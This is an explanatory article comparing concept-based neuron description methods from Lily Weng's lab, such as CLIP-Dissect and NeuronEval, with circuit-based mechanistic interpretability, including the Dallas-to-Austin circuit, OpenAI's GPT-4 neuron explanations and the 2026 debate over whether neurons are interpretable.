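# Concept-Based Interpretability in Lily Weng's Lab Compared with Mechanistic Interpretability

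## What concept-based and circuit-based methods each try to explain

Concept-based interpretability and circuit analysis are two families of methods for explaining how artificial neural networks work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers design the training process but do not write the procedure the network follows. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), they almost never understand that procedure either. Concept-based methods describe the procedure using familiar concepts, such as "dog" or "pet". Circuit analysis traces how the parts of a network affect one another to produce a particular output.

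### Basic terms

A neuron is a unit of a network that outputs a number, its activation, for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron in the example activates only on pets, so its activations are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 stands for a high activation and 0 for a low one. The pictures are the probing dataset, the inputs researchers run through a network to see what its neurons respond to. A neuron description is a short text about which inputs activate the neuron. Here the right description is "pet", because "dog" would leave out the cat and "animal" would wrongly include the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

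A concept, such as "pet", "dog" or "animal", is a property that people can name and that some inputs have and others lack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept more broadly as any reusable unit of information, including units for which people have no natural description. If networks use many concepts that people can't naturally describe, any method that describes concepts in words will miss them.

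Unlike the pet neuron, real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. For example, a polysemantic neuron might activate on both dogs and days of the week. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can represent them with the activation pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. Later layers can distinguish the concepts as long as inputs rarely contain two of them at once. But the first neuron's activation now changes with all three concepts, so it has no clean one-word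 description. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for all their concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this kind of mixing. It is a second model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. In the example above, it would take in the two activations and give out three numbers, one per concept, usually with only one above zero. In the standard version, training minimises

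‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the layer's activations, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of them and z is the list of feature activations. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises having many active features, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal value of a network and observes how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts that ask for the capitals of Italy and France. The researcher copies some activations from the Italy run into the France run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", those activations encode the difference between the two countries. The experiment doesn't show how the network represents what the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers call an intervention ablation when they set a value to zero or to its average, and steering when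 they increase or decrease a value to change the model's behaviour.

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. A very small circuit might consist of a neuron that activates on "Dallas" and helps activate a later neuron for "Texas". Researchers draw circuits as graphs, with the parts as nodes and the influence of one part on another as edges.

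### Weng's lab and the word "mechanistic"

Lily Weng runs the Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab at the University of California San Diego. In *Toward Trustworthy AI*, a talk at Stanford, Weng (2025) presented three lines of work. The first produces automatic descriptions of neurons, beginning with CLIP-Dissect, a tool for image models. The second develops concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts and then compute their output from those scores. The third develops methods for evaluating neuron descriptions. Weng classes the neuron descriptions as "automated mechanistic interpretability", a name that other researchers also use for circuit analysis. Because the label covers both approaches, it is better to distinguish them by what each one explains.

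### From input to neuron, and from neuron to output

Oikarinen and colleagues give an exact answer for neuron descriptions. Write f_k(x) for the activation of neuron k on input x. A description of the usual kind is an approximation, in words, of the function

x → f_k(x)

and it is good to the extent that a reader could use it to tell which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. What the network then does with that activation is a separate function,

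z → the network's output when neuron k has activation z

with the other neurons in the layer held at the values that x gives them. A perfect account of the first function can leave the second entirely open. The pet neuron might push an image classifier towards the answer "dog", or away from "wolf", or it might have no effect on the answer at all.

The lab's paper evaluates only the input side, but it acknowledges that the output side is equally important and that an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly with two different texts. Sharkey and colleagues also prefer descriptions that cover both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) provides some experimental support for this, reporting that combinations of input-based and output-based methods did best on tests of either side.

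Even a two-sided description of a neuron covers only that one unit, across every input in the probing dataset, while a circuit covers many units and the links between them, usually for one narrow task.

### A worked example: from Dallas to Austin

A circuit from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast. The paper traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model, answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The natural route is from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Neither the question nor the answer contains the word "Texas", so if the model takes this route, the middle step must happen inside the network.

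To find it, the team gave every neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to the model's leading candidates for the next word:

attribution of v = v(x) · ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation and m is the sum of the model's scores for its top five candidates. The derivative measures how fast m changes as the activation changes. The team computed it on a simplified copy of the model that replaces curved functions with straight-line approximations valid for the given input. They kept the neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5 per cent of m, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

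From these the team picked 23 by hand because their descriptions looked especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group, which represents the intermediate step, contains only neuron 10965 in layer 6 and neuron 3093 in layer 21.

The team then intervened on one group at a time, multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. This is consistent with those two neurons carrying the identity of the state while others carry the instruction to name a capital. Interventions on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. The exception was the "state" group, so the evidence for its supposed role is much weaker.

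The two kinds of explanation can differ widely for the same neuron, as with neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group. Its automatic description is *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. The team scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. In a majority of cases, this change alone could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The description correctly identifies where in the text the neuron activates, but doesn't mention that it helps turn a state into its capital. Other descriptions in the circuit have similar gaps. A neuron in the "Dallas" group has one that mainly mentions Houston, and a neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

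Still, the circuit depends on neuron descriptions. Without them, the team would have had 257 numbered neurons and no obvious way to choose among them. The descriptions came from an earlier project, which had a language model write 20 candidates per neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Concept-based work thus supplied the descriptions, and interventions then tested whether the neurons behaved as described.

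### How small the circuits are

Arora and colleagues measured circuit size on a simpler task, subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They used two scores. For faithfulness, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and checked how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

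In this formula, m is the margin by which the model favours the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. To measure completeness, they instead knocked out the circuit and left the rest intact, so a perfect circuit scores 0. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and with about 200 both scores were nearly perfect.

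The neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE ones, which surprised people because most recent circuit work had used SAE features in the belief that neurons were too tangled to give small circuits. Reading activations inside each layer's processing block instead of at its output helped, cutting the number of units needed by a factor of about 100.

When the team pruned connections instead of neurons, the circuit was less compact and needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80 per cent faithfulness. The sentences also follow fixed templates, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers have tended to choose tasks that are easy to define and study, which makes circuit discovery look easier than it would be for an arbitrary behaviour.

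Because even 257 neurons are too many for a person to read comfortably, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and naming. It clusters neurons that play similar roles, then writes one description of the input words that drive each cluster and another of the candidate answers that the cluster raises or lowers. A language model predicts these effects from the descriptions alone, and each description's score is the correlation between predicted and true values. On the state-capitals task, human-written and machine-written descriptions scored about equally on the input side, averaging 0.78 and 0.77, but the machine-written ones scored higher on the output side, at 0.81 against 0.65. Earlier researchers had found very similar two-step circuitry in Anthropic's Claude Haiku, so the Dallas circuit is probably not specific to Llama.

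### Where a 2026 survey places the two approaches

Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and uses interventions to establish cause and effect. By that standard, concept-based methods occupy "a middle ground". They look inside the model but typically establish correlations, such as a neuron being active when a concept is present. They become mechanistic when researchers combine them with interventions, for example by ablating the parts of the model associated with a concept and observing the result.

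An input-side neuron description of the kind Weng's lab produces would not meet the survey's definition on its own. It would fit the looser usage of Sharkey and colleagues, who treat describing what activates a component as one step in reverse engineering a network. Under either usage, a description without an intervention is evidence about when a neuron is active, and finding out what the neuron does to the output requires a further experiment. Concept bottleneck models are a partial exception because they route the computation itself through named concepts, and according to the survey they could count as mechanistic.

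The survey is equally critical of circuit analysis, whose explanations are often incomplete. Researchers may find a real causal pathway, such as a layer that retrieves facts about Paris, but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average behaviour on a task but poorly approximate its behaviour on individual inputs.

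Circuit analysis also takes a lot of researchers' time and computing power, and it takes more as models get larger and behaviours more complex. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. The Dallas circuit explains one answer to one short question, but many behaviours that people would like to explain span pages of text.

Finding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it. An intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another, and when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts can compensate. The steering results on the Dallas question may not generalize either, since the team chose the steering factor for each group using that single example. Barez and colleagues regard all of these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers, but they see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and being able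 to guarantee safety.

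## How neurons are given descriptions, and whether one description is enough

Network Dissection, the first method for describing neurons automatically, came out in 2017 and relied on images in which people had labelled every pixel. It matched a neuron to a concept, such as "dog" or "wheel", if the parts of the images that activated the neuron overlapped enough with the parts labelled with that concept. Labelling pixels is slow and expensive, and the method could not name a concept missing from the labels. Two later projects, one from Weng's lab and one from OpenAI, avoided these problems by using another AI model to describe the neurons.

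### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, and all the lists have the same length. When a text fits an image, the inner product of their lists (the sum of the products of matching entries) is high. The method's inputs are the network to be described, a set of unlabelled probing images, and a list of candidate concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words.

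First, CLIP scores every concept against every image. This gives a table with one row per image and one column per concept:

P_ij = I_i · T_j

where I_i is CLIP's list for image i and T_j is its list for concept j. Second, the researcher runs the same images through the network and records the neuron's activation on each one, averaged over the whole picture. Third, the method compares this list of activations with each column of the table and gives the neuron the name of the most similar column. The pet neuron's activations were 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The "dog" column would be high for only two of the six pictures and the "animal" column for all six, so "pet" would win.

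The results depend heavily on how the method measures similarity. In one test using cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, the method named 10 per cent of neurons correctly on average. With SoftWPMI, the researchers' own measure, it named 77 per cent correctly. The researchers suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

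SoftWPMI uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. It starts with the probability, according to CLIP, that a word fits all of them, then subtracts a penalty if the word would also fit the top images of other neurons in the layer. Without the penalty, vague words would be chosen too often. The method is "soft" because it gives each image a probability of belonging to the neuron's concept, from 99.8 per cent for the first image to 97 per cent for the hundredth, so one odd image lowers a word's score without ruling the word out.

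Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on neurons in the final layer of image classifiers, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one class. On a network that recognises types of places, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 58.05 per cent of the 267 neurons tested, compared with 43.82 per cent for Network Dissection, which used human-labelled data. CLIP-Dissect described five layers of a larger network in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. It could also name some neurons whose concept was absent from the probing images. For example, it identified a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs in a dataset with no birds.

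Final-layer neurons are the easiest case, since training pushes each one to represent a single class. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions matched well 65.5 per cent of the time on average. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that one word can't describe every neuron, and that some neurons may do different things at different levels of activation. CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image a neuron activates, and may fail on subjects CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical images.

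They also found that neurons joined by a strong connection (a large weight) tend to have similar concepts. The correlation between weight and concept similarity was only 0.12 across all two million connections into the final layer, and 0.26 among the 50,000 strongest. This is a small step towards circuits because it relates descriptions to the network's connections, but they did not intervene on the network.

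### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, took on a language model. The OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. **Explain.** The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and picked the five that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 received these excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and wrote a short description.
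2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new excerpts.
3. **Score.** The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1.

More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took this to mean that they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity, based on GPT-4's evaluation. But the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only 5,203 descriptions captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

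The team acknowledged several limits. A short text may not be enough to describe a neuron that represents many concepts, or one concept that people have no word for. The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not what effect it has. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and its description would be the same in both cases. Because the descriptions capture a correlation, even a high-scoring description could fail on unusual text.

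CLIP-Dissect can only choose from its list, whereas GPT-4 can write any phrase, such as "words that follow a comparison". But the average GPT-4 prompt for one description was 2,338 tokens, so describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL once would take about 700 million tokens, not counting simulation. Neither method needs human labels. CLIP-Dissect needs images and a model like CLIP that can compare them with text, so it applies to vision networks, while OpenAI's pipeline applies to text. Both methods use only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

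Weng's lab followed up on OpenAI's work in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers suspected that a number after every token made the text hard to follow. Their best alternative gave the model the plain excerpt, followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron strongly, and used about 2.4 times fewer tokens. Five of the researchers rated the descriptions without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The new prompt raised the average rating from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5 when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

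The scores stayed low in absolute terms. On randomly chosen neurons, each prompt averaged about 0.12 with GPT-4, so poorly written prompts were not the main reason OpenAI's descriptions scored badly. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the method and partly to neurons that have no simple function.

### Several concepts per neuron, or a different unit

Weng's lab responded to polysemantic neurons by allowing several concepts in one description. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a paper from the 2024 ICML conference, Oikarinen and Weng approximate a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

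f_k(x) ≈ w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + …

Here c₁(x) is how strongly the first concept is present in input x, and w₁ is how strongly the neuron responds to that concept. Suppose a neuron activates at 3 on dogs and 1 on cats. A one-word method would label it "dog", and a reader would wrongly expect it to ignore cats. The linear description would be "3 × dog + 1 × cat".

Oikarinen and Weng argue that a neuron's weaker activations matter. In the image models they studied, a neuron's very highest activations accounted for only a small part of its effect on the network, and the images that activated it more weakly were often very different from those that activated it most. A method that uses only the top few images would miss the more weakly activating ones.

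*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models. Even neurons highly relevant to one concept also respond to others, but each concept tends to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap. A weighted sum can represent this by giving each concept a different weight. But it can't represent a neuron that activates only when two concepts appear together, and a sum with many terms is harder to read than a single word.

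The alternative is to describe SAE features instead of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* starts from the superposition hypothesis, under which researchers should describe directions, which are particular combinations of activations across the layer. They can describe each direction an SAE finds just as they would a neuron.

However, the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that using a leading SAE of the time to replace the activations at a single point in a language model usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An SAE that loses this much may also lose the part of the computation that an auditor is looking for. Arora and colleagues removed another reason to prefer SAEs when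 they found that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits.

### The dispute of late 2026

Nick Cammarata, who had the original idea for OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had given up on neurons too early. The OpenAI project had found only about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activations as separate "neuron poles". In Qwen3-32B, a recent open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these poles have one main job, another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

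According to the essay, most apparent polysemanticity arises because a neuron's concept grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call these unrelated. Cammarata gives a similar account of the field's most famous example, a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the MIT Technology Review article "We were looking at it wrong", Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

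The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures measure different things, so the jump between them is less dramatic than it looks. The 1.7 per cent appears to be the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict reasonably well from a short text, since 5,203 is 1.7 per cent of 307,200. The 90 per cent is the share that seem to have one main job, and a neuron could easily have one job and still be hard to predict. The figures also come from different models and tools. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the number depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A "Titanic" neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

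In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, and found that most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

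They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions. Given only a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text will rarely resemble what the description covers. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

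Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range. This is compatible with the lab's finding that the highest activations matter little, because 3 per cent of OpenAI's 60,000 excerpts would be about 115,000 tokens per neuron, and the 2023 pipeline showed GPT-4 only 320. Both results suggest that the pipeline based its descriptions on too small a sample.

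In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both times. Its automatic description, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

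This weakens the case for calling such neurons tangled, but it is a problem for methods like CLIP-Dissect and OpenAI's pipeline, which describe neurons from their inputs alone. If a neuron's inputs make sense only in light of its output, these methods will produce a confusing description of a simple neuron.

### The case against

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether Goodfire's result about weak activations holds more widely. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about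 14,000 to about 286,000.

Goodfire's figure also left out a part of the model that processes every token. With that part included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than the original 7.8 per cent. None of this tests the claim that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, which the author plans to examine in a later study. The title therefore goes further than the evidence, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have a clear role.

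In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts the Goodfire results are based on. People want interpretability partly to predict behaviour in situations nobody has seen before, so the descriptions should also be accurate for gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. OpenAI raised much the same worry about its own descriptions in 2023.

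MIT Technology Review also collected objections from established researchers, which *Media Monitor* paraphrases. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

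Potts was responding to the October essay, and the November measurements partly rebut the charge that it was a hunch. They don't resolve Hilton's objection, because knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What this means for labelling single neurons

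Describing single neurons looks more worthwhile than it did in 2023, at least for recent language models, because most of their neurons probably have a role that words can describe. There is less new evidence for image models, the kind CLIP-Dissect is used on, and it comes mainly from Cammarata's essay.

The successes of 2026 don't vindicate the older methods, however. Goodfire's descriptions came from agents that ran experiments on each neuron, which takes much more work than matching its top images to a word. The "John" neuron also suggests that a good description will often have to include how the neuron affects the model's output.

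Even if every description were perfect, an auditor would have too many to read. At Goodfire's error budget, the largest Gemma 3 model relies on about 286,000 neurons for each token, and the auditor would still need to pick out the few that matter for the behaviour in question. In the Dallas example, attribution scores cut the list to 257 neurons.

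## How to tell whether a neuron description is faithful

Testing a neuron description means checking whether it predicts which inputs activate the neuron, and whether the neuron affects the network's behaviour as the description suggests. For example, changing a "years" neuron should change what the model writes about years. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran both checks on OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons.

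### OpenAI's best descriptions under test

For the first check, the team drew 300 descriptions at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own evaluation. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each description, and the team tested whether each one activated the neuron when it appeared in a sentence. It also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

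On average, 64 per cent of the words that fit a neuron's description activated it (precision), and 50 per cent of the words that activated the neuron fit its description (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. One neuron, described as "years, specifically four-digit years", activated on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another.

Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so OpenAI's descriptions do carry information. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 had written the descriptions from each neuron's strongest activations. But the descriptions tested were OpenAI's best, and among them a higher OpenAI score didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

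Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong description can score well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", which the description gets right, so the mistake can show up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5 per cent, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score.

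Other descriptions are too vague to test cleanly. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". The team suggests that a programming language might work better than English for writing explanations.

For the second check, the researchers swapped activations between runs of the model, as in the earlier example with the capitals of Italy and France. Suppose the model is completing "The year after 2023 is", and they replace one neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in this task.

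Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, the team also swapped groups of neurons at once, starting with those whose descriptions scored highest as matches for the concept. The tasks included converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons. Neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, and concluded that there was no evidence that the neurons cause the behaviour their descriptions suggest.

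This failure is partly due to the descriptions rather than the neurons. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's effect, but the descriptions didn't pick them out. Single neurons can also matter in other models, as neuron 8079 did in the Dallas circuit, but Arora's team found it by measuring its contribution to the output rather than from its description.

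### NeuronEval and the pet neuron

Weng's lab concentrated on the first check. The paper that introduced the pet neuron also sets out a framework, NeuronEval, in which every test of a description has the same three ingredients:

- **An activation vector**, which lists the neuron's activation on each input in the probing dataset.
- **A concept vector**, which lists how far the described concept is present in each of the same inputs, according to human raters, existing labels or another model.
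- **A metric**, which compares the two lists and gives a score.

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier evaluation methods into this form. The methods had used many different metrics, often without a stated reason, and the pet neuron shows how much the choice matters. Its activation vector over the dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey and flamingo is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal". Three common metrics are:

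recall = P(concept present | neuron active)

precision = P(neuron active | concept present)

IoU = P(both) / P(at least one)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". The scores come out as follows:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall gives "animal" a perfect score although it is too broad, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores although they are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the others. The usual human study shows people a neuron's top images and asks whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so a description that is too broad can still score well. The lab's crowdsourced study of CLIP-Dissect was of this type.

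The lab then turned the example into two tests that any metric should pass. Both damage a correct concept vector. The missing-labels test removes each label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. With the six animals, doubling the three "pet" labels gives the vector for "animal". A metric passes if the damage lowers the score by at least 0.001 for more than 90 per cent of neurons, both on real networks and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

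Five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Most of the failures were on rare concepts. For example, if a concept appears in one image in a thousand, removing half its labels lowers accuracy (the share of images on which neuron and concept agree) from 1 to 0.9995, too small a drop to pass. WPMI, which is closely related to the measure CLIP-Dissect uses to name neurons, passed with some settings and failed with others.

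Correlation passes when the sample represents the whole dataset, but fails when half the sample consists of top activations, as in OpenAI's scoring. With that sampling, adding false labels in the extra-labels test lowered the score for only 60 per cent of real neurons, compared with 99.9 per cent under ordinary correlation. As in the "2000 and 2001" example, this is because the false labels fall on inputs that don't activate the neuron, and the sample contains too few of those.

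Passing the two tests doesn't prove that a metric is good, so the lab also checked whether each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. It used neurons whose correct description is known, mostly from final layers. Correlation did best, at 0.88 where 1 is perfect, while the version with half top activations scored 0.66. Hidden neurons may differ from final-layer ones, so this ranking is less certain than the results of the two tests.

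In this framework, a polysemantic neuron appears as one whose description is too narrow. Suppose a neuron activates on 100 inputs, 60 containing dogs and 40 containing days of the week, and no other inputs in the dataset contain either. The description "dog" then has a precision of 1 but a recall and IoU of only 0.6, while "dogs or days of the week" scores 1 on all three. The low score shows that the description is incomplete, but not whether the neuron has two separate functions. A description of the "John" neuron that covered only password tools would also score low, even though the neuron always pushes the model towards the same word.

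### What a better metric finds

Measuring correlation over a whole dataset with human raters is expensive, because someone has to check every image for the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this would cost about $600 per description. They cut the cost to 72 cents by showing raters mainly the images likely to affect the result, then weighting the answers to undo the bias this introduces. They also corrected statistically for raters' mistakes, since about 13 per cent of the answers were wrong.

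In a comparison of five methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers, a one-concept version of the lab's linear explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.16, and the other three, including two that use large language models, scored about 0.12. The top method had an advantage because it was the only one designed to fit the whole range of a neuron's activations, which is what the metric measures. The low scores matter more than the ranking, since even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors probably lower the scores somewhat, but a single concept still seems to leave most of what these neurons respond to unexplained.

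### How far the answer depends on the probing data

Even a good metric gives only an estimate, because researchers compute it on a limited set of inputs. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how large the error can be. They treat choosing a description as supervised learning in reverse, because the method searches for a concept that matches a fixed neuron, while supervised learning searches for a network that matches fixed labels. The probing dataset takes the place of the training data, and the method can overfit to it. With thousands of candidate concepts, one may match the neuron on these images by luck.

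The standard theory of learning limits how bad this luck can be. For accuracy, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured score is within

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

of its true score, where N is the number of candidate concepts and n the number of probing images. The chosen concept is then at most twice this margin worse than the best one on the list. With CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.026.

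However, accuracy is one of the metrics that fail both of the lab's tests. IoU passes them, but its margin depends only on the number of images that activate the neuron or contain the concept. If 500 of the 10,000 images do either, the margin grows to about 0.12, and the chosen concept could be 0.23 worse than the best. For comparison, "dog" and "pet" differed by 0.33 in the animal example. The metrics that can detect a bad description of a rare concept therefore need much more data.

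The guarantee rests on three assumptions, which Yan and colleagues call mild: the list of concepts is finite, the metric runs from 0 to 1, and the probing images are independent random draws from the kind of data the guarantee covers. An auditor often can't meet the last one, because the inputs that matter most may be unlike anything in the probing dataset. The bound also compares the chosen concept only with others on the list, so if every candidate is poor, even the best one will describe the neuron poorly.

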